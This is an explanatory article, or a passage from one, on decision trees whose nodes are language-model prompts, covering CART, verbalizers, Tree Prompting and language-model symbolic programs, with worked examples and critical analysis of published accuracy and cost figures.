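# Decision trees and symbolic programs whose nodes are language-model prompts

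## Decision trees, prompts and how they are combined

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A tree of prompts is a classifier that asks a language model (a program trained to continue text) a short series of questions about the input. Each answer determines the next question or, at the end of the series, the label. The questions and their arrangement come from labelled examples, which are inputs that someone has already given the right label.

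Researchers have built such trees in several ways. *Tree Prompting* (Morris, Singh and colleagues, 2023) fits an ordinary decision tree to a language model's answers to many prompts. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* (2024) introduces language-model symbolic programs, which combine plain-language prompts into a decision rule. *ACT* (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025) puts one yes/no question at each node and has a model rewrite the question until it separates the labels well. All three build on the decision tree, a statistical method much older than language models.

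### Learning a decision tree

A decision tree is a hierarchy of tests, called nodes. The first node is the root, and the end points, which hold the labels, are leaves. *Decision trees*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, gives a small example that labels animals. The root tests whether the animal has at least three legs. If it doesn't, the label is "penguin". If it does, a second node tests whether it has at least three eyes, and the label is "spider" if it does and "dog" if it doesn't. An animal with four legs and two eyes goes through both nodes, which make up its path, and is labelled "dog".

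Finding the best possible tree for a set of examples is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on large problems. Most algorithms instead look for a good tree by building greedily from the top, as Google's *Growing decision trees* describes. The algorithm puts all the training examples at the root, scores every available test by how well it separates the labels, and keeps the best one. That test divides the examples into two groups, and this division is called a split. The algorithm then treats each group as a new node and repeats the process, without reconsidering earlier choices.

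The score needs a definition. CART, the algorithm that Breiman and three co-authors described in a 1984 book, commonly uses Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is. It equals one minus the sum of the squared class shares:

Gini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

Here p₁ is the share of the group with the first label, p₂ the share with the second, and so on. Impurity is 0 for a group with only one label and 0.5 for an even mix of two labels. The algorithm scores each split by averaging the impurity of its two groups, weighted by the number of examples in each, and picks the split with the lowest average.

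If the root of a tree holds 100 film reviews, 50 positive and 50 negative, its impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.50. Suppose two questions are available for splitting them.

- **Question A** sends 36 positive and 4 negative reviews to "yes", and the other 14 positive and 46 negative reviews to "no". The "yes" group has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and an impurity of 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The "no" group has an impurity of about 0.358. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.18 + 0.6 × 0.358, or about 0.287.
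- **Question B** sends 35 positive and 15 negative reviews to "yes", and 15 positive and 35 negative to "no". Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, so the average is 0.42 as well.

The algorithm picks question A. Most of the gain comes from the "yes" group, where almost all reviews now have the same label. The "no" group still contains 14 positive reviews, which a further question might separate out.

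Growth stops at a group when all its examples share a label, when no test improves the separation, or when the tree reaches a limit set by the user. *Decision Trees*, a documentation page for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, suggests starting with a maximum depth of three and at least five examples in each leaf. Each leaf takes the majority label of its training examples. If growth stopped after question A, the "yes" leaf would be "positive" and the "no" leaf "negative", and the tree would label 82 of the 100 reviews correctly.

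Such limits matter because a tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit chance patterns in its training examples, which is called overfitting. Another remedy is pruning, in which the algorithm grows a large tree and then removes branches, applying a fixed penalty for each leaf that remains.

Two weaknesses of the method matter to anyone who wants to read a tree as an explanation. Small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, according to scikit-learn, so the questions in a learned tree may be only one of many workable sets. The greedy search can also miss tests that are useful only together. Suppose a label is "positive" exactly when one of two questions gets a "yes" and the other a "no", and all four combinations of answers are equally common. Splitting on either question alone leaves the impurity at 0.50, so neither scores as a useful split, even though the two together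 would separate the labels perfectly.

### Why raw text is a problem

Every test so far relied on a feature, a property recorded for each example, such as the number of legs. Software for classical trees expects a table with one row per example and one column per feature, but a film review is a string of characters. Counting words can produce columns, but a column for "wonderful" has the same value for "wonderful" and for "far from wonderful". Pictures present a similar problem, because the brightness of a single pixel carries almost no information about what the picture shows. Grari and colleagues argue that CART cannot work directly on text or images because it depends on predefined features.

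### Prompts and verbalizers

A language model takes the review as it is. The prompt is the text given to the model to guide its output, and it usually comes from a template with a slot for the input. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting methods, uses the template "Classify the tweet as positive or negative:", followed by the tweet. This is an instruction prompt, because it states the task in words.

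A few-shot prompt instead consists of solved examples followed by the new input. One from the same survey gives "2+2: four" and "4+5: nine", then "8+0:" for the model to complete. The model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a sum spelled out as a word. Neither sort of prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine its output. Few-shot prompts are sensitive to details that ought not to matter. Schulhoff and colleagues report that on some tasks, the order of the examples alone can move accuracy from below 50% to above 90%.

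A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, but a classifier must output a label. A verbalizer connects the two. Schick and Schütze defined it in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (2020) as a function that maps each label to a different word in the model's vocabulary. For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, they chose the words "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great", had the model fill the gap in a phrase such as "It was ___", and took the star rating whose word scored highest.

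For a yes/no question, the simplest verbalizer compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and picks the larger. If the model's provider doesn't release the probabilities, the program can look for the words in the output text. Such a verbalizer discards information about the model's confidence. It gives the same answer when the model assigns 0.90 to "Yes" as when it assigns 0.31 to "Yes" and 0.30 to "No".

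### Fine-tuning and prompt optimisation

The natural alternatives to a tree of prompts are the two established ways to adapt a language model to a task with labelled examples.

Fine-tuning repeatedly compares the model's predicted labels with the true ones and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference. It can need a fair amount of data. When Schick and Schütze fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa in the standard way on ten labelled restaurant reviews, it got 21.1% of the star ratings right, about the same as guessing among five ratings. With 1,000 reviews, it got 63.0% right.

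Prompt optimisation changes a prompt's wording and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) describes it as a search problem in which a program tries candidate prompts, measures their performance and adapts them. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical loop. The program runs the current prompt on half of the labelled examples and collects the examples that the model answers incorrectly. It gives these failures and the prompt to a language model, which writes revised versions, and then keeps the version that scores best on the other half. The study allowed three rounds.

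Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, used a more elaborate loop of this type on six tasks and beat a reinforcement-learning method, which does change the weights, by 6% on average.

### The answer as a feature

The idea that connects prompts to decision trees is short: the answer to a prompt can serve as the feature on which the tree splits. Morris and colleagues start from the observation that text comes with no ready-made features, and they construct them by running prompts. Write x for a text, Pᵢ for the template of prompt number i, M for the language model and v for the verbalizer. The feature is then

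φᵢ(x) = v(M(Pᵢ(x)))

The template wraps the text in a prompt, the model produces an output, and the verbalizer turns the output into 1 or 0. Running a hundred prompts over the training texts gives a table with a hundred columns of ones and zeros, which CART can take as input. Gini impurity, stopping rules and majority labels work as before. Grari and colleagues instead write the questions while the tree grows, one node at a time. In both cases the node is a prompt node, meaning that its test is a prompt that a language model answers about the input.

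An invented tree for film reviews, with three questions, might look like this:

```
1. Does the reviewer praise anything about the film?
     yes -> 2. Does a complaint outweigh the praise?
                 yes -> negative
                 no  -> positive
     no  -> 3. Does the reviewer recommend the film to anyone?
                 yes -> positive
                 no  -> negative
```

For the review "Lovely costumes. I still wanted my two hours back.", the model answers "yes" to question 1 because of the costumes, which leads to question 2. It answers "yes" again, and the review reaches a leaf labelled "negative". This takes two calls to the model, since question 3 is not asked. The leaf is labelled "negative" because most training reviews that took the same path were negative. A leaf's label therefore need not be the one its question would suggest to a reader.

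*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known method that also combines trees with language models, but its trees hold reasoning steps towards the solution of a single problem. In one of its tasks, the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each node is a partial solution. The model proposes next steps and rates each as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and a search procedure keeps the five most promising at every stage. GPT-4 solved 74% of the puzzles this way, against 4% when it wrote out a single line of reasoning. The method involves no training and builds a new tree for every puzzle, so it leaves no fixed set of questions to read or reuse.

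### What it means to inspect a classifier

People who build trees of prompts usually give interpretability as a reason, but they use the word loosely. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part makes sense by itself, as when a node in a medical tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". The paper also discusses proposed European rules under which people could contest an algorithm's decision. An explanation would then have to rest on claims that could turn out false, and there would have to be some way to change the decision if they did.

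As a working definition, a tree of prompts is inspectable if a person can follow the path that led to a decision, apply the same rules to the input without the machine, and dispute a particular step. In the film example, someone might accept that the reviewer praised the costumes but deny that the complaint outweighs the praise. If that objection is right, the review should be classified as "positive", and anyone following the path can see why.

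Not every decision tree meets this definition. Lipton argued that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network, although a single path through it may still be short. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, capped the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable. The type of prompt in each node also matters, because a person can apply a written question as a rule but has to guess the rule behind a handful of solved examples. Morris and colleagues concede that their few-shot trees are hard to interpret.

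Strictly speaking, no tree of prompts is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because nobody can work through the language model's calculation at a node. A person who applies the tree by hand relies on their own reading of each question, which may differ from the model's.

A single long prompt is harder to check than a tree. Agrawal and colleagues print a prompt before and after optimisation, for a system that writes search queries. The original is one line, while the optimised version has sections on purpose, lessons learned and practical strategy, with worked examples and several prohibitions. It is in plain English, and a patient person could try to follow it. But every instruction applies at once, and the output doesn't show which of them decided the case, so a reader has no particular step to dispute. The model could also write out its reasoning, but Grari and colleagues object that such free-form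 reasoning remains hard to verify.

A fine-tuned model doesn't even have a text to read, because what it learned from the examples is in its weights. Some tools estimate afterwards how much each word contributed to a decision, but critics have found that these estimates often fail to capture how the model reached its answer. Even an accurate list of influential words would not be a rule that a person could apply to the next review.

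## Tree prompting: fitting a tree to the answers of many prompts

A few-shot prompt can hold only as many solved examples as fit in the model's context window, the most text it can process at once. Someone with thousands of labelled examples therefore has to leave out nearly all of them. Morris and colleagues designed tree prompting for people in that position who can't or don't want to change the model's weights. Each prompt contains only a few examples, but the tree can contain many prompts, and the full training set determines which of them to use and in what order.

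The method appeared in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Its experiments used models released from 2019 (GPT-2) to 2023 (Llama 2), the largest with 7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about how much a tree would improve a current model's performance.

### Building the tree

The basic version works as follows.

1. Draw a few labelled examples at random from the training data and write them into a template, alternating between the labels. This makes one few-shot prompt. Repeat until there is a pool of prompts, up to 40 in the main experiments.
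2. Run every prompt in the pool on every training text.
3. Use a verbalizer to turn each output into a 1 or a 0.
4. Fit a CART tree to the resulting table, with one column per prompt.
5. To classify a new text, run the prompt at the root, follow the branch for its answer, run the prompt at the next node, and continue to a leaf.

The random draw in step 1 comes from bagging, an older technique that trains many models on random samples of the data so that they make different mistakes. Here each prompt acts as a tiny training set. If two prompts always get the same answer, their columns are identical and the second adds no information to the tree.

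The paper is unclear about how many examples each prompt contained in the main experiments. A caption mentions 128 per class, but the further tests use one-shot and five-shot prompts, and omit five-shot prompts for some datasets because five examples don't fit in the context window.

Step 4 selects the prompt that gives the best split, which may not be the most accurate prompt by itself. Take 100 film reviews again, half of them positive, and a prompt that gets the answer "positive" for only 15 reviews, all of which are positive. As a classifier, it is right for 65 reviews, while question B in the earlier example is right for 70. But the new prompt makes the better split. Its "positive" group has an impurity of 0 and its "negative" group (35 positive and 50 negative reviews) has an impurity of about 0.484, so the weighted average is about 0.412, against 0.42 for question B. CART would pick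 the less accurate prompt and leave the mixed group to later nodes.

A full tree with six levels of nodes has 63 nodes, but each text passes through only six of them.

Morris and colleagues also released a software package with a small demonstration that uses GPT-2, with 100 film reviews for training and 100 for testing. The five prompts are hand-written phrases such as "The acting in the movie was", and the verbalizer compares " Positive." with " Negative." as the continuation. Each prompt alone has an accuracy between 0.50 and 0.65, and the tree reaches 0.70. With 100 test reviews, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the tree's lead over the best single prompt could be due to chance.

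### Other prompts and other features

Random few-shot prompts need no human effort, but they are hard to read. Morris and colleagues therefore tried **instruction prompts** from PromptSource, a public collection of prompts written by people, and used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase them and enlarge the pool. The rest of the procedure and the number of calls to the model stay the same, but people have to do more work because each new dataset needs newly written prompts. In a tree they built this way for tweets with six emotion labels, the root tests whether the underlying emotion is love, and a node further down tests for anger.

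**Dynamic prompts** are generated at each node instead of drawn from a pool, so they can suit the texts that reach that node. A search method called iPrompt has a language model propose prompts that might explain the labels of those texts, then ranks the proposals by how well they explain them. The tree uses the prompt that gives the best split.

The paper includes one such tree for film reviews, with questions written by GPT-4 and answered by GPT-J, an open model from 2021. Six of its seven questions are about praise, worded slightly differently, such as praise for the storytelling, subject matter or dialogue. The other is whether the review mentions cell phones as a significant aspect of the film. That question may well fit a chance pattern in the few reviews that reached its node, though the paper doesn't discuss it.

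**Nearest-neighbour features** replace the verbalizer and keep the confidence information it discards. Suppose a prompt makes the model assign "positive" a probability of about 0.9 for good reviews and about 0.7 for bad ones. These probabilities separate the two groups well, but the verbalizer outputs "positive" every time, so the column is useless.

kNN prompting, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2023, makes use of the difference. It runs the same prompt on a stored set of labelled texts, called anchors, and records the model's output probabilities for each. For a new text, it finds the anchor with the most similar probabilities and takes that anchor's label. The measure of similarity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

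KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where p and q are the two lists of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical and grows as they move apart. Since the tree needs ones and zeros, Morris and colleagues split each predicted label into several yes/no features, one for each possible label.

With GPT-2 Large, a tree on these features averaged 82.1% accuracy across ten datasets, against 81.6% for kNN prompting without a tree. It did better on six datasets, tied on one and did worse on three. Four column headings in the results table are in the wrong order, judging by the training-set sizes printed under them. The half-point gain is small for the added complexity. The variant also requires access to the model's output probabilities, and each node may depend on several prompts, which makes it harder to interpret.

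The last variant is an **ensemble** of trees. Morris and colleagues mostly used gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the remaining errors. Their ensembles had 100 trees with a maximum depth of three, so a two-label task could require up to 300 node visits per text. But all the trees share a pool of at most 40 prompts, so the program can run each prompt once per text and reuse the answer.

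### What a tree costs

Averaged over the datasets, a single tree used 6.2 to 8.9 model calls per text, depending on the model, compared with 40 for the two rival methods in the paper. Ensembles of trees used 32.3 to 36.2, which removes most of the saving. Boosting the trees multiplied the number of calls by 3.6 for GPT-J. The factor of 5.7 stated in the paper is correct only for GPT-2 Medium.

Training is much more expensive, because every prompt in the pool has to run on every training text. SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, has about 67,350 training texts, and 40 prompts would require

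40 × 67,350 = 2,694,000 calls.

GPT-J averages 8.9 calls per text, so the same number of calls would classify about 300,000 new texts. All 13 datasets together have about 305,000 training texts, which would require 12.2 million calls for each model. Morris and colleagues mention no subsampling in their main experiments, so they presumably made calls on that scale. They varied the amount of training data only in a separate test. A user who can make fewer calls could fit the tree to 5,000 of the SST2 texts with 200,000 calls, though the tree might be less accurate.

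Both the tree and the rival methods need the answers to all 40 prompts on the training texts, so this step takes the same computation for each. Using a single prompt takes less because it needs no training.

With dynamic prompts, each training text passes through at most one node per level, so a search that tests c candidates at each node of a tree with d levels makes up to c × d calls per text. For ten candidates and six levels, that is up to 60 calls instead of 40. The program also has to run the prompt search at every node, which Morris and colleagues warn can substantially increase the computation needed for training.

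### Comparison with other ways to use many prompts

The main experiments cover 13 text-classification datasets with 2 to 14 labels. Morris and colleagues compared the tree with a single few-shot prompt and with two simpler ways to combine 40 prompts. The greedy method adds prompts to an ensemble in order of their accuracy on held-out training data. The boosting method uses AdaBoost, which gives more weight to the texts that the prompts chosen so far get wrong. Both methods run every prompt on every new text. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

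| Model | Parameters | One prompt | Greedy | Boosting | Tree | Ensemble of trees | Calls per text (single tree) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 45.6 | 57.8 | 62.9 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 45.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 51.4 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 62.0 | 72.8 | 74.1 | unknown | unknown | 6.6 |
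| GPT-J | 6 billion | 69.7 | 80.4 | 76.1 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 73.1 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 84.8 | 85.9 | 6.6 |

The tree and ensemble accuracies for GPT-2 XL are unknown because of an error in the paper. The table lists the same values as for GPT-2 Medium on all 13 datasets, to the decimal, but different call counts, so somebody probably pasted the wrong rows. The error is in both the October 2023 preprint and the conference version. In both versions, a tree raises GPT-2 Small's average accuracy from 44.3% to 60.5% according to the text, but from 45.6% to 66.7% according to the table. The table's averages are more reliable because they match its 13 columns, and they show a larger gain.

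The gain over a single few-shot prompt is large for every model with usable figures, but part of it doesn't require a tree. With a single prompt, GPT-2 Medium labelled only 22.1% of the IMDB film reviews correctly. Because there are two labels, reversing every answer would have given 77.9%, compared with 81.1% for the tree. A tree makes this reversal automatically because each leaf predicts the majority label of the training examples that reach it. Any method that checks a prompt's answers against labelled data could do the same.

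Newer models need tree prompting less. GPT-J scored 77.3% on IMDB with one prompt and 93.1% with a tree. In tests by Grari and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 92.3% on a subset of IMDB when prompted to reason step by step, with no solved examples.

With GPT-J, the tree beat boosting by 6.8 points on average, but nearly all of that lead came from two datasets. On DBPedia, where the task is to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the tree scored 97.5% and boosting 22.3%. On TREC, which has six types of question, the tree scored 83.2% and boosting 70.4%. On the other 11 datasets, the two methods were within a tenth of a point of each other on average. With Llama 2, boosting was slightly ahead on those 11.

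Morris and colleagues note that boosting fails when there are many classes but don't explain why. The problem must be in how boosting combined the prompts, not in the prompts themselves, since one few-shot prompt got 89.7% on DBPedia with GPT-J and the greedy ensemble got 93.8%. A version of boosting that handled DBPedia's 14 labels properly might have matched the tree's accuracy.

On the 11 datasets where accuracy was about equal, boosting still made 40 calls per text, while the tree averaged 8.9 across all the datasets. When Morris and colleagues plotted performance against the number of calls, the tree often did better than both ensembles with the same number of calls, most clearly on datasets with more than two labels. The results therefore better support trees as a way to combine prompts with few calls than as an especially accurate way to combine them.

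### Changing the verbalizer, the prompts and the model

Morris and colleagues repeated the comparison on four datasets (FPB, MR, IMDB and SST2) with GPT-2 Small and at most five calls per text on average. They report the results as accuracy, but an appendix gives the same numbers as ROC AUC. For two labels, ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

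This probably explains an apparent contradiction in the paper. A single tree with about five calls averages 86.6 in this test, while an ensemble with up to 40 prompts averages only 78.9 in another table, which compares it with GPT-3. Both use GPT-2 Small, instruction prompts and the same four datasets. The first figure is almost certainly an AUC and the second an accuracy, so the gap doesn't show that the single tree is better. The greedy and boosting columns are also in opposite order in the two versions of the results, so it is safest to compare the tree with the better of the two.

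Read as AUC, the averages are these:

| Prompts | Verbalizer | Better baseline | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | "Yes" / "No" | 0.665 | 0.724 |
| Few-shot | Class names | 0.666 | 0.734 |
| Instructions | Class names | 0.851 | 0.866 |

Using "Yes" and "No" instead of the class names makes little difference here, which is useful for tasks whose labels aren't meaningful words. The source of the prompts matters far more. Instructions raise the tree's score by 0.132, twice what the tree adds to few-shot prompts. When the prompts are already good, the tree adds only 0.015.

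The fuller results in the appendix, however, show that performance can depend heavily on the verbalizer. With five-shot prompts on SST2, GPT-J's tree has an AUC of 0.97 with class names but 0.58 with "Yes" and "No". The greedy and boosted ensembles also have an AUC of 0.58 with "Yes" and "No". The tree has no useful feature to split on if none of the prompts produces answers related to the label.

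The researchers also chose the prompts and built the tree with one model, then ran the tree with another. A tree built and run with GPT-J had an average AUC of 0.85 over four datasets. When GPT-J ran trees built with any of the four GPT-2 models, the average was 0.72. The loss was between 0.07 and 0.15 for every pairing of models. This makes sense, because CART fits the tree to patterns in one model's answers, including its consistent mistakes, and another model's answers have different patterns. The transferred trees still did better than transferred single prompts. But anyone who runs a tree on a provider's model would have to retest it, and perhaps refit it, whenever the provider changes the model.

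### Small training sets

A tree needs more labelled data than a simple vote among prompts does. Morris and colleagues trained boosted trees on different fractions of five datasets, using GPT-2 and ten instruction prompts. On three of the datasets (FPB, IMDB and MR), the trees sometimes did worse than the greedy and boosted ensembles when data was scarce, but overtook them with more data. In the kNN comparison, the tree's largest loss was on CB, which has only 250 training examples, where it scored 58.2% against 62.1% without a tree.

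The cause is overfitting, which affects all decision trees. Eight levels of yes/no answers can produce 256 leaves, more than CB has examples, so a leaf's "majority" may be a single text. A pool of 40 prompts also gives the algorithm 40 chances at every node to find a split that looks good by luck. Morris and colleagues suggest larger training sets and a limit on the tree's size relative to the data. Neither helps a user with 250 examples much, who would probably do better with a well-chosen prompt or a vote.

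### Later work

More recent research also treats answers as features, sometimes without a tree. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, used typed decision models, which are services that take a text and a set of questions and return a probability for every possible answer. A language model proposes the questions, and the program fits a logistic regression to the answers before scoring each question. The regression adds up the answers with learned weights and converts the total into a probability for each label. A question can therefore score well even when the service chooses the wrong answer, as long as the answers separate the labels.

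They compared this with the prompt optimiser GEPA, which scores a prompt by the label the model picks. On eight difficult test configurations, GEPA's text search closed a median of 35% of the gap between a plain prompt and a published specialised method, while their search closed 72%. When GEPA was also given solved examples and a fitting step, it closed 66%, which was not significantly less. Fitting before scoring therefore seems to account for much of the gain, although the solved examples may have helped too. Each search fitted its questions on 400 labelled texts and cost a median of $1.66, so this approach doesn't need millions of calls.

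A tree also saves less money in their set-up. A typed decision model answers many questions about a text in one request, and the one they mainly used is priced by the length of the input. Skipping the questions off the path saves only the cost of including those questions, since the user pays for the text anyway. The saving is much larger when each question needs a separate call with the full text, as in the 2023 experiments.

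*Tree-of-Prompts* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) keeps the tree but uses it mainly during training. The method groups the training examples by the sort of prompt that would solve them, writes an improved prompt for each group, and then divides the groups again. Each leaf has a complete prompt for one sort of case. For a new input, one model call reads a guide to the leaf prompts and picks one, and a second call uses that prompt to produce the answer, regardless of the tree's depth. On tests of function calling, mathematics and reasoning, the method beat PromptAgent, which refines a single prompt, by 1.4% with GPT-4o-mini and by 4.6% with the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

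*MYOPIA* (2026) got less favourable results when it tested trees on image classification, with a vision-language model (which accepts pictures as well as text) answering at each node. In all 12 combinations of dataset and model, the tree was less accurate than asking for the label directly in one call. Adding the list of possible labels to GPT-4o's node prompts changed its accuracy by between −5 and +4 points on small samples, which was never enough to match the direct call. In any tree, a wrong answer near the root sends the input into the wrong branch, and later nodes can't send it back. Fitting a tree to the model's actual answers, as Morris and colleagues do, gives some protection because the leaf labels already account for mistakes the model makes consistently, but erratic mistakes remain a problem.

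Morris and colleagues hoped to go beyond trees to a "program of prompts" that could move between nodes the way ordinary software calls functions. *Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners* took up a similar idea in 2024. Its programs are still trees, but a language model writes the rule at each node from the examples that reach it, so the method doesn't need a fixed pool of prompts.

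## Language-model symbolic programs: rules written by a model and joined by branches

*Large Language Models are Interpretable Learners*, by Ruochen Wang and five co-authors at UCLA and Google, appeared as a preprint in June 2024 and at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. The method is the same in both versions, but some results differ by more than ten points.

### From neural networks to prompts

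The method builds on neurosymbolic programs, which mix neural networks with ordinary operations such as addition and if-then-else. The designer defines a domain-specific language, which specifies the operations a program may use and how they can be combined. An algorithm then searches that language for the program that best fits the labelled examples.

People can read the symbolic operations but not the networks. Adding networks helps a program handle raw pictures and text, but it also makes more of the decision depend on learned weights that people can't read. If the program has no networks, it stays readable, but an expert has to design suitable operations for each dataset and may overlook something important. The search also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm must find the program's structure and the networks' weights together.

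Wang and colleagues replace the networks with prompts. A language model with fixed weights θ acts as a different function for every instruction s placed before the input x:

f_s(y | x) = f_θ(y | x, s)

Here y is the label. Learning means searching for the instruction whose predictions have the lowest error on the training examples, without changing the model's weights. Wang and colleagues call the result inherently interpretable because the instruction is in plain language, but the network that applies it is as opaque as before.

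### A grammar with three parts

The domain-specific language of a language-model symbolic program (LSP) fits on one line:

α ::= x | LLM(x, s) | switch({α = yᵢ : αᵢ})

The symbol "::=" means "is one of", and α stands for any program. The first option, x, is the input. LLM(x, s) gives the model the input and an instruction s, and returns the label the model predicts. A switch runs a program that returns a label yᵢ, then runs the sub-program αᵢ for that label.

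Each module therefore predicts a label, whereas a node in a yes/no tree only answers a question. A root module for film reviews might have the rule "positive if the reviewer praises the acting or the story, otherwise negative". All reviews that it labels "positive" go down one branch, including some negative reviews that praise the acting. The next module on that branch has a rule written for this group and can relabel the negative ones. If its rule doesn't cover a review, it returns the label from the module above.

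Later nodes can correct a mistake made at the root, because every branch can still lead to any label. This works only for mistakes that follow a pattern, since the learner model can write a rule about them only from several similar cases.

An LSP's final label is the last module's prediction, whereas tree prompting uses the majority label of a leaf. If the answering model consistently misapplies a rule, correcting the error in an LSP therefore requires another rule.

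### How a program grows

The learner model writes the rules and the answering model applies them, though one model can do both. With the settings for text tasks, training works as follows.

1. Start with an empty program.
2. Run the program on a random batch of 64 training examples and record the leaf that each example reaches.
3. Pick the leaf with the most wrong labels.
4. Show the learner model a random sample of the labelled examples at that leaf. Ask it to explain the patterns it sees and then write one rule that predicts the labels. Repeat this with new samples to get up to eight candidate rules.
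5. Score the candidates on the examples at the leaf and keep the best four. Each one produces an extended copy of the program.
6. After extending every current program in this way, keep the best four programs and go back to step 2. Stop after four rounds and return the best program.

Beam search keeps several programs at once, which reduces the risk of committing to an early rule that looks promising but doesn't lead to a good program. For picture tasks, each batch has only four examples to save money.

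Step 3 chooses the leaf with the most errors, so both the error rate and the number of examples at the leaf matter. A leaf with nine errors among 30 examples is chosen before one with three errors among four.

CART would choose differently in step 5 because it scores how well a test splits the examples, whereas a candidate in an LSP presumably has to label them correctly to score well.

Each round adds one module to a program, and there are at most four rounds, so a finished program has at most four rules. Wang and colleagues report that most programs reach a final label within three steps and present this as evidence that the trees stay manageable, but the four-round limit already guarantees much of that.

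The wording of the request in step 4 seems to matter little. With three paraphrases, accuracy on the task described next was between 97.5% and 99.3%, compared with 96.8% for the original wording. On two bird tasks, accuracy with the paraphrases was within about four points of accuracy with the original.

### One input on its way through a program

The symbolic task DT-Hard has inputs such as "x1=A1; x2=B2; x3=C1" and four nonsense labels. Each variable has two values, so there are only eight different inputs. The list of true rules in the conference version reduces to this table:

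| | x3=C1 | x3=C2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 have the same number (A1 with B1, or A2 with B2) | foo | bar |
| x1 and x2 have different numbers | sin | han |

The learner model has to work this out from labelled examples. One program that it wrote has an accuracy of 96%, and it handles the input "x1=A1; x2=B2; x3=C1" like this:

```
root:         some rules for sin, bar and han; otherwise foo   -> foo
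foo branch:   if x1=A1 and x3=C1, then sin                     -> sin
sin branch:   if x2=B2 and x3=C1, then sin                     -> sin
```

None of the root's specific rules applies, so the input gets the default label "foo", which is wrong. The module on the "foo" branch corrects it to "sin". That module's rule is too broad, because it ignores x2 and would also give "sin" to "x1=A1; x2=B1; x3=C1", whose true label is "foo". The third module uses x2 and also labels the original input "sin".

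The program is much clumsier than the table, and its modules partly repeat each other. But a written rule can mention several variables at once, so the program avoids the trouble greedy decision trees have with tests that are useful only together, such as those on x1 and x2 here.

### IL-Bench: tasks that need learning

A language model can use the meanings of the words "cat" and "dog" to tell the animals apart without any training examples, so this kind of task can't be used to test whether a method learned anything from the labelled data. Wang and colleagues therefore built IL-Bench, a set of 16 tasks that a model cannot solve from the class names.

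Three are **symbolic tasks** like DT-Hard. A small synthetic decision tree generates the labels, so the true rules are known and background knowledge doesn't help.

Six tasks use descriptions of birds. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from pictures in CUB, a standard collection for telling similar species apart. It compared each picture with pictures of other species so that the description would include distinguishing details. Symbols such as "class_1" replace the species names. Without training examples, none of the tested models did better than guessing.

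The remaining seven tasks use **pictures of creatures from Palworld**, a video game released after the tested models' training data ended. Each task groups three to five creatures that look alike, again with symbols in place of names. Current models have probably seen the game, though, and a model that recognises a creature could write its name into a rule.

### Accuracy

Wang and colleagues compared LSPs with four methods that optimise a single prompt: APE, OPRO, APO and PromptAgent. These four differ mainly in how they search for new wordings. Each method could try up to 100 candidates. The conference version adds tree prompting to the comparison, using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-2. GPT-3.5 was the main model for text tasks throughout. For image tasks, the preprint used Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and the conference version used the newer Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table gives average accuracy in per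 cent.

| Method | Text, 2024 | Text, 2025 | Pictures, 2024 | Pictures, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSP | 77.3 | 78.5 | 84.5 | 96.8 |
| PromptAgent | 72.4 | 72.4 | 54.7 | 66.3 |
| APO | 70.7 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 76.4 |
| APE | 67.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 47.5 |
| OPRO | 55.5 | 55.5 | 49.3 | 28.1 |
| Tree prompting | – | 65.6 | – | 67.2 |

LSPs have the highest average in every column. The prose of the conference version repeats the preprint's margins of 4.89 points on text and 20.09 on pictures, but its tables show slightly larger margins.

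On text, LSPs' lead comes mostly from the symbolic tasks. In the conference version, LSPs average 98.6% on the three symbolic tasks, compared with 83.5% for PromptAgent, and 68.5% on the six bird tasks, compared with 66.3%. LSPs did best on four of the bird tasks but lost to PromptAgent by 13 points on albatrosses. Even where they won, the rules were often weak. LSPs scored 65.8% on waxwings and 62.5% on waterthrushes, both two-label tasks where guessing would get 50%.

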